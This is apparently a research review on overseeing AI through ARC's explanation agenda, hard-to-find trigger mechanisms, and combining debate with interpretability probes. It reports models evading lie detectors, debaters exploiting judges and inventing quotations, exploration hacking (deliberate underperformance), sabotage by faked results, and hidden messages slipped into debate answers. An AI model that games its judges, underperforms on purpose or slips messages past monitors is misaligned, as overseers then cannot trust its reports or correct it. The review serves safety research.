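The result about circuits shows that an inspector with only the finished circuit can fail. It leaves open whether a hint could help. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman conjectures that a hint can help with a particular kind of surprising behaviour. He builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

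Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be a very unlikely coincidence. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The probability that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

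Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input that ends in ten zeros into an output that ends in ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that a computer could check it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a circuit C and a string π, called the advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept;
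- for 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice works somewhat like a proof, but V can accept weaker evidence. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ values of the scrambled part of the input end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that the circuit has property P is therefore about 1/e, or 37%. When it does, V has to accept it, and the only available reason is that the circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged. V may then also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

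If V had to reject all random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a puzzle with quickly checkable solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. Many theoretical computer scientists also think Neyman's weaker conjecture is false, as its supporters acknowledge. Neyman reports that in some experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure behind the property was very obvious, as expected if the conjecture is true, but small circuits have little room for subtle structure. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a later post from the same research programme, proves that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

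Each of these versions of the conjecture requires only that a suitable advice string exists, and none gives an inspector a way to find it. The two prime factors of RSA-2048 also exist, and anyone could check them with one multiplication, but nobody has managed to find them. If an advice string has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, too many to try even if V checks each one instantly. The conjecture could therefore be true while the explanation for a network's behaviour remained as hard to find as the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

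The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes three challenges: defining an explanation, finding one for an important behaviour, and checking whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened for the reason the explanation gives. It identifies finding an explanation as the likely main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to think that would be tractable.

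Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent finds far more complicated behaviours, so he hopes that a similar search could find explanations for those too. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

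Primality testing is a reason for caution about that hope. Fermat stated the theorem behind his test in 1640, but nobody had an efficient test that excluded the Carmichael numbers until more than three centuries later. Mathematicians had explained by 1899 why those numbers pass Fermat's test, but the explanation refers to their prime factors, which nobody can find quickly for a large number. Similarly, an overseer could have a correct general explanation of a model's answers but be unable to use it to find out why the model gave a particular one.

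### What an inspector could learn from training

A developer has the training data and every intermediate version of the weights, as well as the finished network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues suggest that this extra information might be enough to find an otherwise undetectable trigger, as having the attacker's secret key would be. They would like researchers to study versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made.

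This idea has since become central to the research centre's plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that if someone could rewrite a network's weights in the way cryptographers think possible, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The centre plans instead to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. If a model learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the record would include that fact, and an overseer could use it to predict the effects of the model's plans, even if no person had known it.

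A complete description isn't always a useful explanation. In principle, the rules of a few board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully describe AlphaZero, a program that learned those games by playing against itself. This description is very short, but an inspector would have to repeat the whole training run to learn anything from it about a particular move. The researchers are considering a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use. They don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify and use structure. The 2026 account says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

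David Matolcsi worked on the programme until January 2025 and had become very sceptical of it by the time he left. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some facts a model learns, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so a method for explaining networks has to accept them as given. But if the method also accepts "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" as given, a deceptive model could pass without anyone finding the reason for its good behaviour.

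In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to the group argued that the method should prefer simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while a rule that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher also dropped an earlier idea that the researchers would have to choose which behaviours to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, they now hope to learn a single explanation of about the same size during training and use it to answer typical questions about the network. This makes the plan clearer and easier to test but also, as the researcher conceded, more ambitious.

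The recent technical progress is on a much simpler problem, estimating the average output of a simple network with random weights. The researchers have an algorithm that does this by analysing the weights, and it uses less compute than running the network on many random inputs. The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest to improve such algorithms. These methods matter because tests on samples can miss rare behaviour, just as random checks can miss a single flaw in a long argument. But networks with random weights haven't been trained, so the results don't show that anyone can find a mechanism produced by training.

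Researchers have made less progress on telling one mechanism from another. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. According to the 2026 account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researchers have paused most work on it while they study why models perform well at all.

### Whether ordinary training would hide a mechanism this well

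The strong version of the question now depends mainly on the third premise. Nobody has shown that gradient descent builds undetectable mechanisms when no one is deliberately trying to produce them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think their own construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Gradient descent makes many small improvements, and a partly built cryptographic scheme probably gives the model no benefit, so there would be little to guide training towards a complete one.

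They consider a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still largely can't understand most trained networks. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish the difficulty described by the theorem, which rules out every efficient tool for an inspector who has only the finished circuit. Researchers may fail to understand a network because their tools are immature, and the decision-tree defence shows that a good tool can make a detection problem easy.

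A network could also resemble the Fermat test, with one computation that succeeds for two different reasons. This may arise more naturally because it wouldn't require anything as precise as cryptography. But Christiano has looked for a real example and found none. The model would also be unable to distinguish the two reasons, unlike a debater in an obfuscated argument.

If developers kept rewarding a model for passing inspection while improving the inspection, each round of training could favour mechanisms that were harder to find. This is speculation so far. In the lie-detector experiments, models got past the probes by choosing different lies or shifting their activations, and neither method needed a mechanism that every efficient inspector would miss.

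There is better evidence for obfuscated arguments than for hard-to-find mechanisms. The evidence from the physics debates is informal, but people produced actual examples without cryptography or a network to optimise. The theorem for hard-to-find mechanisms is stronger, but no one has confirmed an example in a network produced by ordinary training.

Unlike the judge, an inspector can also study the model's training. The judge receives only the finished argument, and even a full record of the debater's work wouldn't identify the flawed step, because the debater never knew which step it was. But the debater's disbelief in its conclusion comes from a computation the network learned during training. An inspector who followed that training might learn how the network represents such a judgement, although no one has yet done this for a large model.

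A better detector could expose many lies that an earlier one missed, but it would not help against a mechanism that no efficient detector can find.

| | Obfuscated argument | Evaded detector | Hard-to-find mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The flawed step in an argument for a false conclusion | A lie whose wording or activations the detector scores as harmless | The computation that causes the output |
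| Who knows where it is | Neither debater, though both know the conclusion is false | Possibly nobody at first, but researchers who know the right answers can find it | The attacker, if someone planted it; possibly nobody, if training produced it |
| Why it is missed | Finding it takes more computation than the debaters have | The detector has blind spots, or training has moved the model's activations across its boundary | No efficient inspection of the finished network can find it, or nobody knows one that can |
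| Whether a better detector would help | It couldn't locate the step, but it could show that the debater disbelieves the conclusion | Often, until the model trains against the new detector | Only if an efficient detector exists and someone can find it, perhaps by following training |

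## What each failure means for using debate and interpretability together

Debate can miss an obfuscated argument and a probe can miss a lie, but usually for different reasons, so an overseer who uses both might catch with one what the other misses. There are at least four ways to combine them, including one published proposal from 2020. The case for the other three is based on reasoning about how debate and probes work, and a limited search found no experiments that test them on obfuscated arguments.

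### Four ways to combine them

The simplest way to combine debate and interpretability is to show the judge a probe's score. When the debate ends, the overseer restores each debater to an earlier state, asks it whether its conclusion is true, and gives the judge the probe's score along with the transcript. The judge only needs to treat the score as evidence with a known error rate. But this makes the probe part of training, unless the overseer shows scores only to judges whose verdicts aren't used in training.

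In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) suggested that the debaters inspect each other. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, debate before a human judge. The cross-examination rule lets each question an earlier version of the other, and Hubinger's scheme also lets each examine that version's network. If Alice finds deceptive or dangerous reasoning in Bob, she can win the debate by showing the judge the evidence.

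This would help against an obfuscated argument. In the RSA example, the honest debater knows that the claim is false but can't find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Evidence that the opponent had also run a primality test and got the same result would give the honest debater a short argument that the judge could follow.

Hubinger had doubts about his own proposal. The game requires the second debater to defend an answer it considers less likely, so it makes arguments it doesn't believe. A rule against deception would have to permit this while forbidding the dangerous kind. The only rule he suggested was to train models that care about nothing beyond the current debate, which he thought might be difficult to enforce. He also expected trouble in teaching debaters to use the tools, because examples of caught deception require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to make. That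 objection has weakened a little, because Cooney and colleagues, among others, have since trained models to lie for research.

Bob can also dispute what Alice has found. He might say that the pattern in his activations represents what the judge would reject, not what he believes. Alice would then need to show what the pattern does, for example by changing it and checking whether Bob's answers to related questions change too.

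A more ambitious way to combine the two is to hold the debate about the network itself. Alice explains why the model gave its answer by making claims about parts of the network, and Bob disputes one of them. The judge tests only that claim, perhaps by switching off a component and running the model again. If this worked, it would give people a checked account of a network far too large for anyone to read.

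But an explanation of a large network is a long argument, so obfuscation can return. Suppose Alice claims that nothing in the network represents the conclusion as false. She divides the network into ten parts and says that none of them does, then divides one of those parts in the same way. Her claim fails if even one component represents the conclusion as false. Bob may be sure that such a component exists, because the model behaves in other settings as if the conclusion is false, but not know which part to challenge. He is in the same position as the honest debater in the RSA example.

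The opposite claim is much easier to debate. If Bob says that a particular component carries the disbelief, the judge can test that component and ignore the rest. Debates about internals are therefore more useful for confirming a specific suspicion than for assuring an overseer that nothing is wrong.

A recent protocol from Li and colleagues, which covers the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, shows how an overseer could handle the difference. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim, which needs only a majority. If she is lying, at least a quarter of those papers are wrong, as with the drug studies, so Bob can pick one at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she claims only a bare majority, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses.

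The claim "No component represents disbelief" is sensitive in this way, so the protocol would reject it. A claim about what most components do might pass, but it wouldn't rule out the exception an overseer cares about. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the related worry that putting what a model has learned from rules of thumb into deductive form might require "very large argument trees".

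The most cautious combination keeps the probe out of the debate and out of training. The probe checks the winner after the judge has decided, and if it raises an alarm, experts with more time review the conclusion. The debaters are then not rewarded for fooling the probe, as long as nobody uses its alarms to adjust them. Developers would find that condition hard to meet, because they will want to fix a model that keeps setting off alarms.

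Even careful review by experts won't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A flagged conclusion therefore has to stay unaccepted until someone finds independent support for it, or the same argument will win again in the review.

### Four situations an overseer could face

What debate and interpretability can achieve together depends on what is hidden. Here, the internals count as obfuscated if the available tools can't detect that the debater disbelieves its own argument, either because its activations look harmless or because nobody can find the mechanism.

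| Situation | Judge sees a probe reading | Debaters inspect each other | Debaters argue over an explanation | Probe audits the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the argument is obfuscated | The judge can reject the conclusion | The opponent can demonstrate the disbelief | Works for a specific finding, but is more than the judge needs | An alarm holds the conclusion back |
| Only the internals are obfuscated | Silence may distract from a real flaw | The opponent can still win by naming the flaw | Moves the debate away from the flaw | The debate exposes the flaw before the audit |
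| Both are obfuscated | No warning | No evidence to present | A second argument whose flaw nobody can find | No alarm |
| Neither debater knows the conclusion is false | An accurate reading doesn't reveal the mistake | No disbelief to find | Might expose a bad reason for the belief | No alarm |

When only the argument is obfuscated, belief-reading works as its supporters hope, and the ways of combining it with debate differ mainly in how long they would keep working. Readings that the judge or the debaters use during training affect the reward, so the model may learn to defeat them. An audit avoids that pressure, but training still rewards obfuscated arguments that win, and the audit catches them only afterwards.

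When only the internals are obfuscated, debate can succeed without interpretability. In the software example, the reviewer wins by pointing out that the production system runs a different version of the library, regardless of the results of probing the coder. But a judge might count it in the coder's favour if the probe detects no deception. A specific flaw that the judge has checked should outweigh any probe result about the coder's sincerity.

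If both the debate and the model's internals are obfuscated, combining the two methods gives the judge no reason to doubt the conclusion. Only the rules of the debate still offer protection. Prover-estimator debate can still stop the dishonest side from benefiting from obfuscation, but it also rejects sound arguments that are equally fragile.

When neither debater knows that the conclusion is false, a tool can't find hidden disbelief. Suppose the model judges bridge designs partly by how well the report is written, and both copies believe that an unsafe bridge is safe. An explanation of the network might include that rule, which engineers would immediately recognize as bad. None of the other combinations offers this way to catch the error, but it depends on someone finding the relevant part of the explanation. Ordinary debate may help too, because the opponent is rewarded for finding flaws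 even in a conclusion it believes.

### How much a silent probe should reassure a judge

A flag from a probe and the absence of a flag can provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a judge who has read a debate thinks there is a 20% chance that the winning claim is false, and a probe flags 90% of false claims and 1% of true ones. For simplicity, assume that debaters who defend false claims always know the claims are false.

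Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are false and 800 are true. The probe flags 180 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones, so the probability that a flagged claim is false is 180/188, or about 96%. It doesn't flag the other 20 false claims or the other 792 true ones, so the probability that an unflagged claim is false is 20/812, or about 2.5%, down from 20% before the probe.

Now suppose training pressure has cut the probe's true positive rate to 30%. The probe flags 60 of the 200 false claims and misses the other 140. It also flags 8 true claims.

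| Flags among false claims | Flags among true claims | Chance the claim is false after an alarm | Chance the claim is false after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |

The absence of an alarm is now very weak evidence, since it lowers the judge's estimate only from 20% to 15%. An alarm is still strong evidence because the probe rarely flags true claims. The last row shows that this depends on the false positive rate staying low, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the rate can rise sharply on unfamiliar data.

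The judge may also not know that the probe has become less accurate. A judge who relied on the original error rates would estimate a 2.5% chance that a claim was false when the chance was really 15%. An overseer could guard against this by regularly testing the probe on debaters trained to defend claims they know to be false, and keeping those test cases out of all other training.

Honest mistakes weaken the probe's silence as evidence that a claim is true in the same way, even if nothing is wrong with the probe. Suppose the debater believes half of the 200 false claims. A probe with the original error rates misses 10 of the 100 claims that the debater knows are false, and 99 of the 100 that it believes. Of the 901 claims that the probe doesn't flag, 109 are false, or about 12%. A judge would therefore need to know how often the debater is mistaken as well as how often the probe is.

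### When both methods miss the same cases

The safety case sketch suggests that developers could build a decent case by combining the argument from debate with others, including evidence from a model's internals, even if each argument has flaws. It adds that the arguments must be independent, and the benefit depends heavily on this condition.

With the same 200 false claims and 800 true ones, suppose debate misses 20 false claims and the probe also misses 20. Debate passes every true claim, and the overseer accepts a claim only if it passes both checks. If the misses are unrelated, the probe catches 90% of the false claims that debate misses, so only 2 pass both.

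But suppose 20 of the false claims are especially hard, so that each method misses 82% of those and 2% of the other 180. Each method still misses 20 in total, but on average about 13.5 false claims now pass both, nearly seven times as many as before. If the two methods miss exactly the same claims, all 20 get through and the probe catches nothing that debate missed.

| Overlap between the misses | False claims that pass both checks | Chance that an accepted claim is false |
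|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2 | 0.3% |
| Concentrated on the same hard cases | 13.5 | 1.7% |
| Complete | 20 | 2.5% |

There are good reasons to expect debate and interpretability to fail in some of the same cases. A probe that has learned to predict a supervisor's opinion will miss the cases that fool supervisors. If the debaters are copies of one model and share a mistake, neither may raise a good objection, and a probe may find no disbelief to detect.

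Training could increase the overlap further. A dishonest debater that faces both checks earns a reward only when it gets past both, so training favours claims that do. Claims like the 2 in the table's first row might be rare in a test set but common among the claims a trained debater chooses to defend. Cundy and Gleave saw this happen with a single detector. The models learned to tell mostly the lies it missed.

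An overseer can therefore learn little from each check's separate error rate, and needs to know the share of false claims that pass both, measured on debaters trained under the same conditions as the ones in use. Using different sources of evidence for the two checks might also reduce that share. The Jacobian lens, for example, doesn't learn from people's labels, so it wouldn't directly inherit their blind spots, though it has others.

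Adding a check also rejects more true answers. If debate wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and the probe wrongly flags 1%, requiring both to approve rejects about 11%. An overseer who mainly fears deception may accept this, but it makes debate's existing weakness slightly worse.

### What debate achieved in 2026 experiments

The figures above assume that debate catches 90% of false claims. Recent experiments show that its benefit to weak judges varies widely and depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

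In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique of it. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, the judge evaluated Alice's solution without a critique. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to calculate the reward.

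Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as she learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions included comments written in the voice of the judge or of Bob. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is modest. The stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

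Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their 150-word limit stopped Bob from dominating through length, but it may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors.

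One of their side experiments is directly relevant to belief-reading. They used known answers to train Bob on two separate tasks. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly at convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict. Evidently, a debater can work out an answer that it can't get a weak judge to accept, and an overseer might learn some of what the argument didn't convey from an accurate reading of the debater's internals. However, Bob learned to classify from correct labels, which an overseer wouldn't have for the hardest questions.

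Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges without training any models. A strong model answers a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the comparison, called consultancy, the first model defends its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, and reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

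| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
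| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

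This result suggests a risk in showing a judge a probe reading. A judge that stops checking when given a critic's opinion may also stop when given a score, especially one that looks precise. The probe would then replace the debate instead of adding to it. An overseer could test for this by giving the judge deliberately wrong readings on questions with known answers.

People may respond to debate differently from weak models. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate, but people who heard only one expert argue for an answer didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Voting weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people. Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, although that drop narrowly missed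 statistical significance.

When groups of similar people discussed their verdicts, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected themselves. The opposite happened in more diverse groups. An overseer who sends flagged conclusions to an expert panel would therefore have reason to choose a diverse panel and collect each member's verdict before any discussion.

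Like Carro and colleagues' short debates, the other two experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and they say the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format.

### Gaps in the safety case for debate

The safety case sketch, by four researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute, helps to show where internal evidence would be most useful. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch imagines an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection, where it might sabotage the work by faking results. The argument depends on four claims:

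1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can.
2. When they play that well, the agent gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that this argument isn't strong with current techniques. A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear finished even though the debaters could still do much better.

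Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create models that persistently underperform in debates on certain topics but not on others. Weaker judges slowed the models' improvement in one experiment, and longer debates slowed it in the other. The researchers think exploration hacking could be a significant problem for debate. It would be a particular problem for recursive debate, because that method is meant for weak judges and long arguments.

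Internal evidence can help here because a transcript can't contain an argument that neither debater made. The sketch says developers will very likely need new techniques that look inside the model. One idea is to use an explanation of the network to predict whether training stopped because the debaters had found their best strategies or because they had stopped exploring. Another idea, which needs no access to internals, is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged and check that her reward doesn't fall much.

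An ordinary lie detector may not be enough, however. A debater can leave out an objection without saying anything false, so a probe trained on false statements might miss the omission. Researchers would need a tool that shows when a model considers an argument but doesn't use it. The Jacobian lens can sometimes list words that a model never outputs, which is a start, but this falls far short of proving that no unused argument exists.

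Another gap is that the sketch covers only settings where a few errors can't do much damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and debate training has reduced its share of bad actions to 0.1%, an average of one per run. If the errors are independent, sabotage that takes 20 bad actions will almost never happen, but sabotage that takes only one will happen in about 63% of runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

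A probe that checks each action before the agent carries it out could lower the risk. If the probe caught 90% of bad actions, it would let through 0.1 per run on average, and about 10% of runs would include at least one that got through. If it caught only 30%, about 50% of runs would. At either detection rate, a false positive rate of 1% would also stop about 10 harmless actions per run. The calculation assumes that the probe misses bad actions at random, but an agent that was trying to cause harm would choose the actions most likely to pass.

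Human error may be the hardest problem to fix. If most people share a bias, the judge will reward answers that fit it, and a debater may learn to give those answers even when it knows they are wrong. A probe could in principle reveal this, because the debater would not believe what it was saying. But if people with the same bias labeled the probe's training data, the probe might also classify the answers as true.

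Internal evidence helps least with arguments that are sound but unstable, because an overseer who accepted one would be relying on the probe not having flagged a problem. According to the sketch, it is safe for prover-estimator debate to give no answer in these cases, but not very useful if that happens often.

### Correct verdicts that carry other information

Even a debate that always reached the right verdict could influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, examines a debater that has an aim besides winning. Many arguments can win the same debate, so the debater can choose one that also serves its other aim.

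The paper demonstrates this with a version of doubly-efficient debate for judgements that involve chance. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of a computation is 1. Bob can challenge the report, but the judge rejects it only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. Alice can therefore shift all her reports slightly up or down and still win. She can use the direction of the shift to tell the judge the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the judge has learned the whole answer.

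As a partial remedy, the paper has Bob check several rounds at a time, which makes persistent shifts in one direction easier to catch. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signal studied in the paper, so the transcript may still contain hidden messages.

The same freedom exists in ordinary-language debates. An agent asked whether a drug is safe might answer correctly but choose, from a hundred accurate studies, the ones that also make a particular manufacturer look good. A probe for dishonesty would have nothing to detect, because the agent believes every statement it makes. The safety case sketch describes a similar risk in research, where an agent could fill papers with claims that are true but subtly misleading. To catch this, an overseer would have to read what the agent is trying to achieve, which is harder than reading whether it believes one conclusion.

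### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

The search found no experiment in which judges or debaters get evidence from a model's internals while dealing with an obfuscated argument. Research on debate and research on interpretability have remained largely separate. Studies of debate measure whether a judge reaches the right answer from a transcript, and studies of lie detectors test single models on checkable statements.

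A useful test would need debaters that can recognize that a conclusion is false but can't locate the flaw in the argument for it, and researchers who know both that it is false and where the flaw is. A simple way to arrange this is for researchers to multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret and have the debaters argue over the product, as in the RSA example. Some judges would see only the transcript, some would also see a probe reading, and some would see a probe reading that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

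Such a test would show whether judges use the readings well and how often debate and the probe fail together. A harder version would use ordinary language, so that judges couldn't just learn to distrust arguments about factoring. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) offers a partial model. In its debates over detective stories, one debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Both have the same evidence, and the researchers know who is guilty. But those debates last six turns, and an obfuscated argument would need a case so complicated that even a debater who knew the culprit couldn't find the false step in the argument against the innocent suspect.
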